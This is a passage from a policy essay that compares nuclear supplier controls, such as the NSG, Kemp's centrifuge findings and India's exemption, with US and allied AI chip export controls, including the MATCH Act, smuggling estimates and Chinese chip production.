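In a passage reproduced in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025), Kemp compares the wartime enrichment plant at Oak Ridge with a later centrifuge plant. Oak Ridge employed 12,000 people and used almost three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, Kemp writes, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that made enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria, run off one diesel generator and cost perhaps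 $20 million in 2014.

Kemp examined 21 centrifuge programmes in about 20 countries. MIT News' *3 Questions* reports that the research included interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), 14 countries acquired centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources". Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, writes in the review *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that 13 out of 20 countries built enrichment facilities without outside help. This is a different test, since a small programme may still have had foreign help.

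The cases are all countries that had centrifuge programmes, so they can show that building one was feasible, but not how many governments gave up because the parts were too hard to buy. Most of the countries that developed centrifuges, such as Italy and Sweden, never built a nuclear weapon. Kemp argues that if so many countries could have built the bomb and didn't, something other than a shortage of equipment was holding them back. He therefore wants governments to put more effort into reducing the security threats and the prestige that make countries want nuclear weapons.

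Kemp would still keep some controls. According to Jenkins, he accepts that they force a country to develop centrifuges itself and spend time fixing faults, and that they can keep high-performance machines out of reach. They may also do more damage to a badly run programme. Kemp cites Libya, and possibly Iraq, as cases where the state's own institutions were the main obstacle and technology controls added to its difficulties.

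According to Kemp, Pakistan took six years to complete its centrifuge design, while countries that developed simpler designs themselves took an average of two. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, attributes the four-year difference to the design Khan stole rather than to export controls. Khan's plans were incomplete and inaccurate, the design was harder to make than the one Pakistan had been working on, and nobody had passed on the practical knowledge behind it. Pakistan might have been quicker without the stolen design.

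Buying abroad did expose Pakistan and its customers. Khan's network later supplied Iran and Libya with centrifuges that used the same parts, so intelligence agencies learned which orders to look for. Britain and the United States knew by 2000 that Khan was shipping technology to Libya. In 2003 they traced parts from the factory to a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, and intercepted it. Knowing the design also helped those who sabotaged Iran's enrichment plant. This is good evidence that watching a supply chain can reveal a secret programme, but it doesn't show how long refusals delay one.

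Kemp's argument counts against a chip cartel, but it depends on the required technology staying the same. He writes that the technologies needed to make nuclear weapons "have remained static" while countries' industries have improved. The argument therefore applies more to a country that wants one fixed AI capability than to one trying to keep up with the leading developers.

### India's exemption and the charge of privilege

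In September 2008 the NSG exempted India from its requirement for full-scope safeguards. India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and suppliers had formed the group in response to an Indian nuclear test. The United States lobbied hard for the exemption because it wanted nuclear trade and a closer partnership with India. In return, India pledged to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones, open the civilian ones to IAEA inspection and continue its voluntary halt to testing. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the last to hold out for stricter terms.

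Supporters could say that the deal put more of India's reactors under inspection than a refusal would have. The group decides by consensus, which had let France block stronger controls for years in the 1970s. Any member with doubts about the deal could also have used its veto in 2008 to stop the group from weakening them, but none did. A small member has the same formal veto as a large one, but it has to be willing to annoy a powerful partner to use it.

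The group has found it harder to agree on full membership for India, which it began considering in 2011. The United States and Russia supported India, while China opposed it and, Gheorghe reports, favoured Pakistan. In 2025 India and Pakistan were still outside the group, although Maletta and colleagues list them among six states that have declared they will follow its guidelines. India has not been the only exception in practice. China has sold nuclear technology to Pakistan, which is also outside the treaty. In 1994, members worried that Russia was breaking its commitments by supplying India with enriched uranium and a power plant.

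Pakistan has long complained that India gets special treatment. Other developing countries object to the whole arrangement. Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits its parties to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing states, argues that restrictions on peaceful trade break that promise and that all countries should negotiate any rules together. The United States replies that Article IV doesn't create an unconditional right to buy, and that a supplier may first judge whether a sale fits the treaty's other aims.

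There is little sign that the NSG has kept many countries from having nuclear power. Maletta and colleagues cite several studies of why civilian programmes succeed or fail, which mostly point to domestic politics and economics. Many countries outside the group also use its work. Its chair reported in 2015 that 79 UN member states had adopted nuclear control lists. But rules that do little economic harm can still be unfair, and the Indian exemption made it harder to argue that the NSG's rules depended on a country's conduct rather than its friendship with powerful states.

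Fear of this complaint was one reason France opposed meetings after 1977 and one reason Britain took its centrifuge proposal elsewhere in 1981. A chip group would be more exposed to the complaint because it would have fewer members and no treaty in which its buyers had already accepted the basic rule.

### Separating the controls from everything else

Early (2020), in *Article Review 136*, accepts that the balance of power affects what buyers can get, but thinks there is a simpler explanation for the trends Gheorghe describes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, and more agreements followed, including regional nuclear-weapon-free zones. Norms against the bomb grew stronger. After India's test, suppliers also understood better what a buyer could do with a reprocessing plant. These changes would have reduced sales and new weapons programmes even if the balance of power had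 stayed the same.

The South Korean case has the same problem on a smaller scale. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975, while the United States was pressing South Korea's suppliers and the country depended on American protection. According to the documents, France and Canada changed their terms, and South Korea then lost its best route to plutonium. We can't tell from them what South Korea would have done if it had faced the same refusals without putting an American alliance at risk.

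This kind of evidence is much more useful for tracing particular sales than for estimating how many bombs the controls prevented. It supports the claim that suppliers can withhold a large, specialised plant when a powerful government presses them to, and it shows that the early rules missed a buyer who assembled a plant from industrial parts. Estimating the NSG's total effect would require knowing which countries would have gone ahead with weapons programmes without it, which is hard to establish because the countries that stopped had several reasons for doing so.

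Early suggests a test that could separate the two explanations. Gheorghe predicts that as China and Russia challenge American power, the suppliers' cartel will weaken and more countries will acquire nuclear weapons. If sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants rise sharply in the ten to twenty years after 2020 while the treaty and its norms remain in place, the evidence will favor her theory over his.

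## What chip export controls have shown since 2022

The chip-supplying states have never formed a group like the NSG, but since 2022 they have tried parts of the idea. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and the United States also restricts AI chips. The trial is only partial because the controls mainly target China instead of setting conditions that any buyer could meet, and because the United States has written most of the rules.

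### American rules and later partners

In October 2022 the United States stopped sales of its best AI chips to China and restricted the equipment and expert help that Chinese factories would need to make their own. Nvidia responded by designing slightly slower chips that stayed within the limits. The Commerce Department concluded that these chips were nearly as good for training AI models and tightened the limits a year after the first rules, but Chinese companies had already bought a lot of them. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on one of these slower designs, the H800, according to Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls* (2025), a study from the Washington think tank CSIS.

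Chinese factories could also still buy Dutch and Japanese equipment. Both governments announced new controls in March 2023, but Japan's took effect in July and the Dutch ones in September. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, according to a Financial Times analysis of customs data that CSIS cites. Most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan. Some of the increase might have happened anyway, but the timing suggests stockpiling. Belfield argues that chips are hard to stockpile because they age quickly, but this applies much less to chipmaking machines, which a factory can run for many years.

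The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 came closest to setting NSG-style terms for buyers everywhere. It let eighteen close partners, including the other four chip-supplying states, buy AI chips with few limits, imposed caps on most other countries, and kept China, Russia and some others largely shut out. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it.

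American policy on chips for China has changed direction several times since. Washington stopped sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the much faster H200 if the US government received 25 per cent of the proceeds. Under a rule of January 2026, officials review such sales case by case instead of presuming that they will refuse them. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s under licence, and that Congress is preparing to ban sales of the next generation, Blackwell, for at least 18 months.

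The other suppliers had no vote on any of this. NSG members also decide their own licences, so the nuclear rules wouldn't necessarily have stopped Washington from approving a particular sale. But when the United States wanted to change the conditions of supply for India in 2008, it needed every other member to agree. If the Netherlands gives up sales of lithography machines to slow China's chip industry, it has no assurance that Washington won't let China buy the finished chips. The arrangement has held so far despite this uncertainty. The Netherlands has tightened its controls several times since 2023, according to *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (Stan, 2026).

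### What the allies' laws allow

All the allies can require licences for chips and chipmaking equipment that no multilateral agreement covers. The Netherlands used an EU regulation that lets member states act alone for public security. Japan used a 1949 trade law to control 23 more types of equipment. When CSIS compared the countries' laws in early 2025, it found that the American government has several other powers that its partners mostly lack.

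| Power | United States | Netherlands | Japan | South Korea and Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control listed goods beyond the multilateral lists | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blacklist particular buyers | Yes, including Chinese chip firms | No, except through sanctions | Only for weapons of mass destruction and some military uses | Yes, but more narrowly |
| Control unlisted goods because of their use | Yes, including advanced chipmaking | Mainly weapons of mass destruction and military uses | Weapons of mass destruction and military uses | Weapons of mass destruction and military uses |
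| Stop citizens and firms from helping Chinese chipmakers | Yes | No | No | Not through export controls, but other laws restrict some help |
| Control goods made abroad with its technology | Yes | No | No | No |

The foreign direct product rule, in the last row, makes American controls extraterritorial. It lets Washington require a licence for a machine that a foreign company builds abroad, if the machine is the product of American technology. In December 2024 Washington extended the rule to some foreign equipment containing any chip of American origin, including chips made with American machines. CSIS concludes that that category covers practically every chip in the world.

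Without such a rule, companies can avoid controls by moving production abroad. In 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences to export three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. According to a World Bank analysis, Japanese companies moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries and carried on selling. This was legal, but it defeated much of the purpose of the controls.

The allies also apply their controls more loosely than the United States does. US officials have usually started from a presumption of refusing licences for China, but Japan said in 2023 that it would not. Kevin Wolf, a former American export-control official, told the Senate that the 2023 deal left Japanese and Dutch companies free to sell China things that their American competitors could not. The NSG has a procedure for consulting a member that has refused a sale, which is meant to deal with this problem, but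 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands have no public equivalent.

The existing multilateral groups couldn't easily fill these gaps. The Wassenaar Arrangement normally updates its lists once a year, and every member, including Russia, must agree to the changes. Adding a new item can take up to three years. The Arrangement's founding document also says members won't direct it against any state or group of states, which rules out a China-wide ban. Some members have coordinated controls informally without Russia, an approach sometimes called "Wassenaar minus one".

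Still, weak laws can't explain the whole delay, as CSIS acknowledges, because Japan and the Netherlands acted in 2023 under powers they already had. Similarly, in the inverter case of the 1970s, governments could have controlled the goods years before they agreed to do so.

### Pax Silica and the MATCH Act

Washington is now trying two ways to keep other suppliers' export controls aligned with its own. One is Pax Silica, a voluntary arrangement it launched in December 2025 with Japan, South Korea and several other countries. Members declare that they will cooperate on the AI supply chain, from minerals to data centres, reduce their dependence on risky suppliers and protect sensitive technology. The declaration is not legally binding, contains no shared control list or licensing conditions, and does not require members to consult one another before making a sale that another member has refused.

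Taiwan took part in the launch as a guest but did not sign the declaration. In January 2026 it endorsed the principles in a separate statement with the United States. A separate statement is one way to avoid the problem of Taiwan's diplomatic status, though it would be harder to use for a binding agreement.

The Netherlands joined Pax Silica in June 2026. That same month its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, travelled to Washington to lobby against the second approach, the MATCH Act (Quell 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). A bipartisan group of senators introduced the bill in April. It would give allies with large chip industries 150 days to bring their equipment controls into line with Washington's. If they didn't, the United States would restrict their companies' sales itself.

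The bill would cover EUV machines, which ASML has never delivered to China, and the previous generation, immersion lithography machines that use deep ultraviolet light. It would also cover servicing at certain Chinese factories. Suppliers keep some leverage after a sale because these complicated machines need parts, repairs and software updates. Earlier versions of the bill would have banned this servicing outright. Faisal reports that negotiators have since softened the ban, so that a company like ASML would need American permission.

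Supporters want to stop China from buying elsewhere what American companies can't sell it. This would protect those companies from being undercut and help the controls stay effective longer. After the October 2022 rules, one US official admitted that the controls would lose their effect over time if other countries didn't join.

The Dutch government objects mainly to the US setting its export policy. Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to", and that he would ask the US administration not to enforce the bill if it passed. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "extremely unwise" in Paris on 2 December and argued that existing agreements were enough, as Dagblad010's *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML* (2026) reports. Dutch MPs wrote to Congress that the restrictions could weaken the technological lead they are supposed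 to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Netherlands at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to a Politico report relayed in Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", and that Europe's controls were effective, with "no leakage". Even if he is right about leakage, the main American complaint is about sales that European law permits.

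ASML also has a lot of revenue at stake in China. Chinese customers accounted for 29.1 per cent of its sales in 2025, or about €9.5 billion, according to *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The company expects that share to fall to about 20 per cent in 2026. Sjoerdsma has warned that ASML might have to stop doing business in China altogether, but the softened rule on servicing makes that less likely. AI demand has also brought ASML record sales elsewhere, which should make lost sales in China easier to bear.

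By 4 December the bill was close to passing. Congressional leaders had agreed to attach it, the Blackwell ban and a measure on tracking chips to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed, and a vote was expected in mid-December. Jetten had announced a direct appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026).

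The MATCH Act fits Gheorghe's theory that a great power has to organise a supplier cartel by putting pressure on the other suppliers. Under the Act, the Netherlands would lack the kind of veto that France had for years over full-scope safeguards in the NSG. The American approach is faster and may bring Dutch rules into line within months. But it relies on American technology inside foreign products, which gives foreign companies a reason to design that technology out. ASML would find this difficult because its light source comes from California.

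### How many chips get through?

Belfield expected in 2024 that smuggling would stay minor. The best-known estimate, from Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), is that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they had to work from indirect evidence, such as news reports of individual deals.

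Whether 140,000 chips is minor depends on the comparison. Analysts at SemiAnalysis, a research firm, forecast that Nvidia would legally sell China about a million H20s that year. By number of chips, smuggling would then have added 14 per cent. But an H100 does basic AI calculations about 6.7 times as fast as an H20. If all the smuggled chips were H100s, the calculation is

140,000 × 6.7 ≈ 940,000 H20s

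So smuggling could have nearly doubled the raw computing speed that China got from legal H20 sales. At the low end of the range, 10,000 chips, it would have added only about 7 per cent. The range is so wide that Belfield's expectation could be right or badly wrong. The H20 compares better when running models than when training them, because it has fast memory.

Court cases confirm that large smuggling deals happen. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, or roughly 5,000 chips at $30,000 each. Faisal reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that smugglers were getting computers containing Nvidia chips into China.

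The Chip Security Act, the tracking measure in the defence bill, would require the Commerce Department to make companies track the location of exported AI chips or keep checks on stocks of them, according to Faisal. Nvidia has also said that it will require foreign companies that rent out its chips to use software that can track the chips. Both measures resemble the early phases of Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, though they rely on one country's law and one company's contracts. Neither would stop a Chinese company from renting chips in a foreign data centre, which is legal in many cases. Another part of the defence package is meant to restrict such rentals.

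### What China can make

Belfield also thought Chinese self-sufficiency was years away. For the most advanced lithography, the evidence supports this. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype EUV machine. It could generate EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Chinese companies were closer to self-sufficiency in the older immersion machines. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, was testing a domestic one in 2025.

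China doesn't need EUV to make AI chips, though. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, which suggests that Kessler's figure was too low. Each 910C has about four-fifths of the raw speed of an H100, so the 2026 plan is equivalent to about 470,000 H100s.

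Some of that output came from a failure of the controls. In a separate CSIS paper on DeepSeek, Allen reported that TSMC had made more than two million processor dies for Huawei through intermediaries. A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuit, and each 910C needs two, so these would be enough for a million 910Cs. Huawei's production figures therefore overstate what China could manufacture on its own.

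With so many processors in stock, memory became the tighter limit. The United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, including memory made in South Korea, but Chinese companies had already stockpiled it. SemiAnalysis argued in 2025 that memory would limit Huawei's output once those stocks ran out. That year, Huawei announced that its next chips would use memory of its own design, and the Chinese memory maker CXMT was preparing to produce an older generation of high-bandwidth memory.

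China has also restricted exports of materials whose supply it dominates. It produces nearly all of the world's gallium and refines about nine-tenths of its rare earths, metals used in chips, magnets and chipmaking machines. It began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in 2023, and banned their sale to the United States in December 2024, a day after Washington announced new chip controls. In October 2025 it announced rare-earth controls that would apply even to some goods made abroad, closely following the American model.

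That threat worked, at least for a time. In November 2025 China suspended the October rules for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its blacklist to companies majority-owned by those already on it. Pakistan had nothing comparable to withhold from its nuclear suppliers. A chip cartel has to consider what its members need to buy from China, and some depend on Chinese minerals more than others.

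### The three-month gap

China's best AI models are close behind the American ones. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best model with downloadable weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, trailed the best public closed models by about three months. He based this on benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

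We can't tell from Moonshot's three-month lag how much time chip controls have gained the United States, because we don't know how far behind Moonshot would have been without them. The controls made no difference if it would have been three months behind anyway, but they set it back four months if it would otherwise have been a month ahead. Raschka also found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind, even though Amazon can buy as many Nvidia chips as it can afford. Something other than chip supply must explain at least part of these gaps.

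Chinese developers can also make up for a shortage of chips by improving their algorithms, learning from the outputs of American models, or using chips they stockpiled, smuggled or rented abroad. Some of these methods depend on American companies reaching a result first, so a developer relying on them could stay three months behind for years without being able to take the lead.

Benchmarks also measure how well a model answers, not how many people or agents can use it at once. Controls could leave the best Chinese model close to the frontier but make it expensive to run for millions of customers. To detect this, researchers would need to compare how much computing power Chinese and American companies have, what they charge and how often they have to limit use, preferably before and after a change in the rules.
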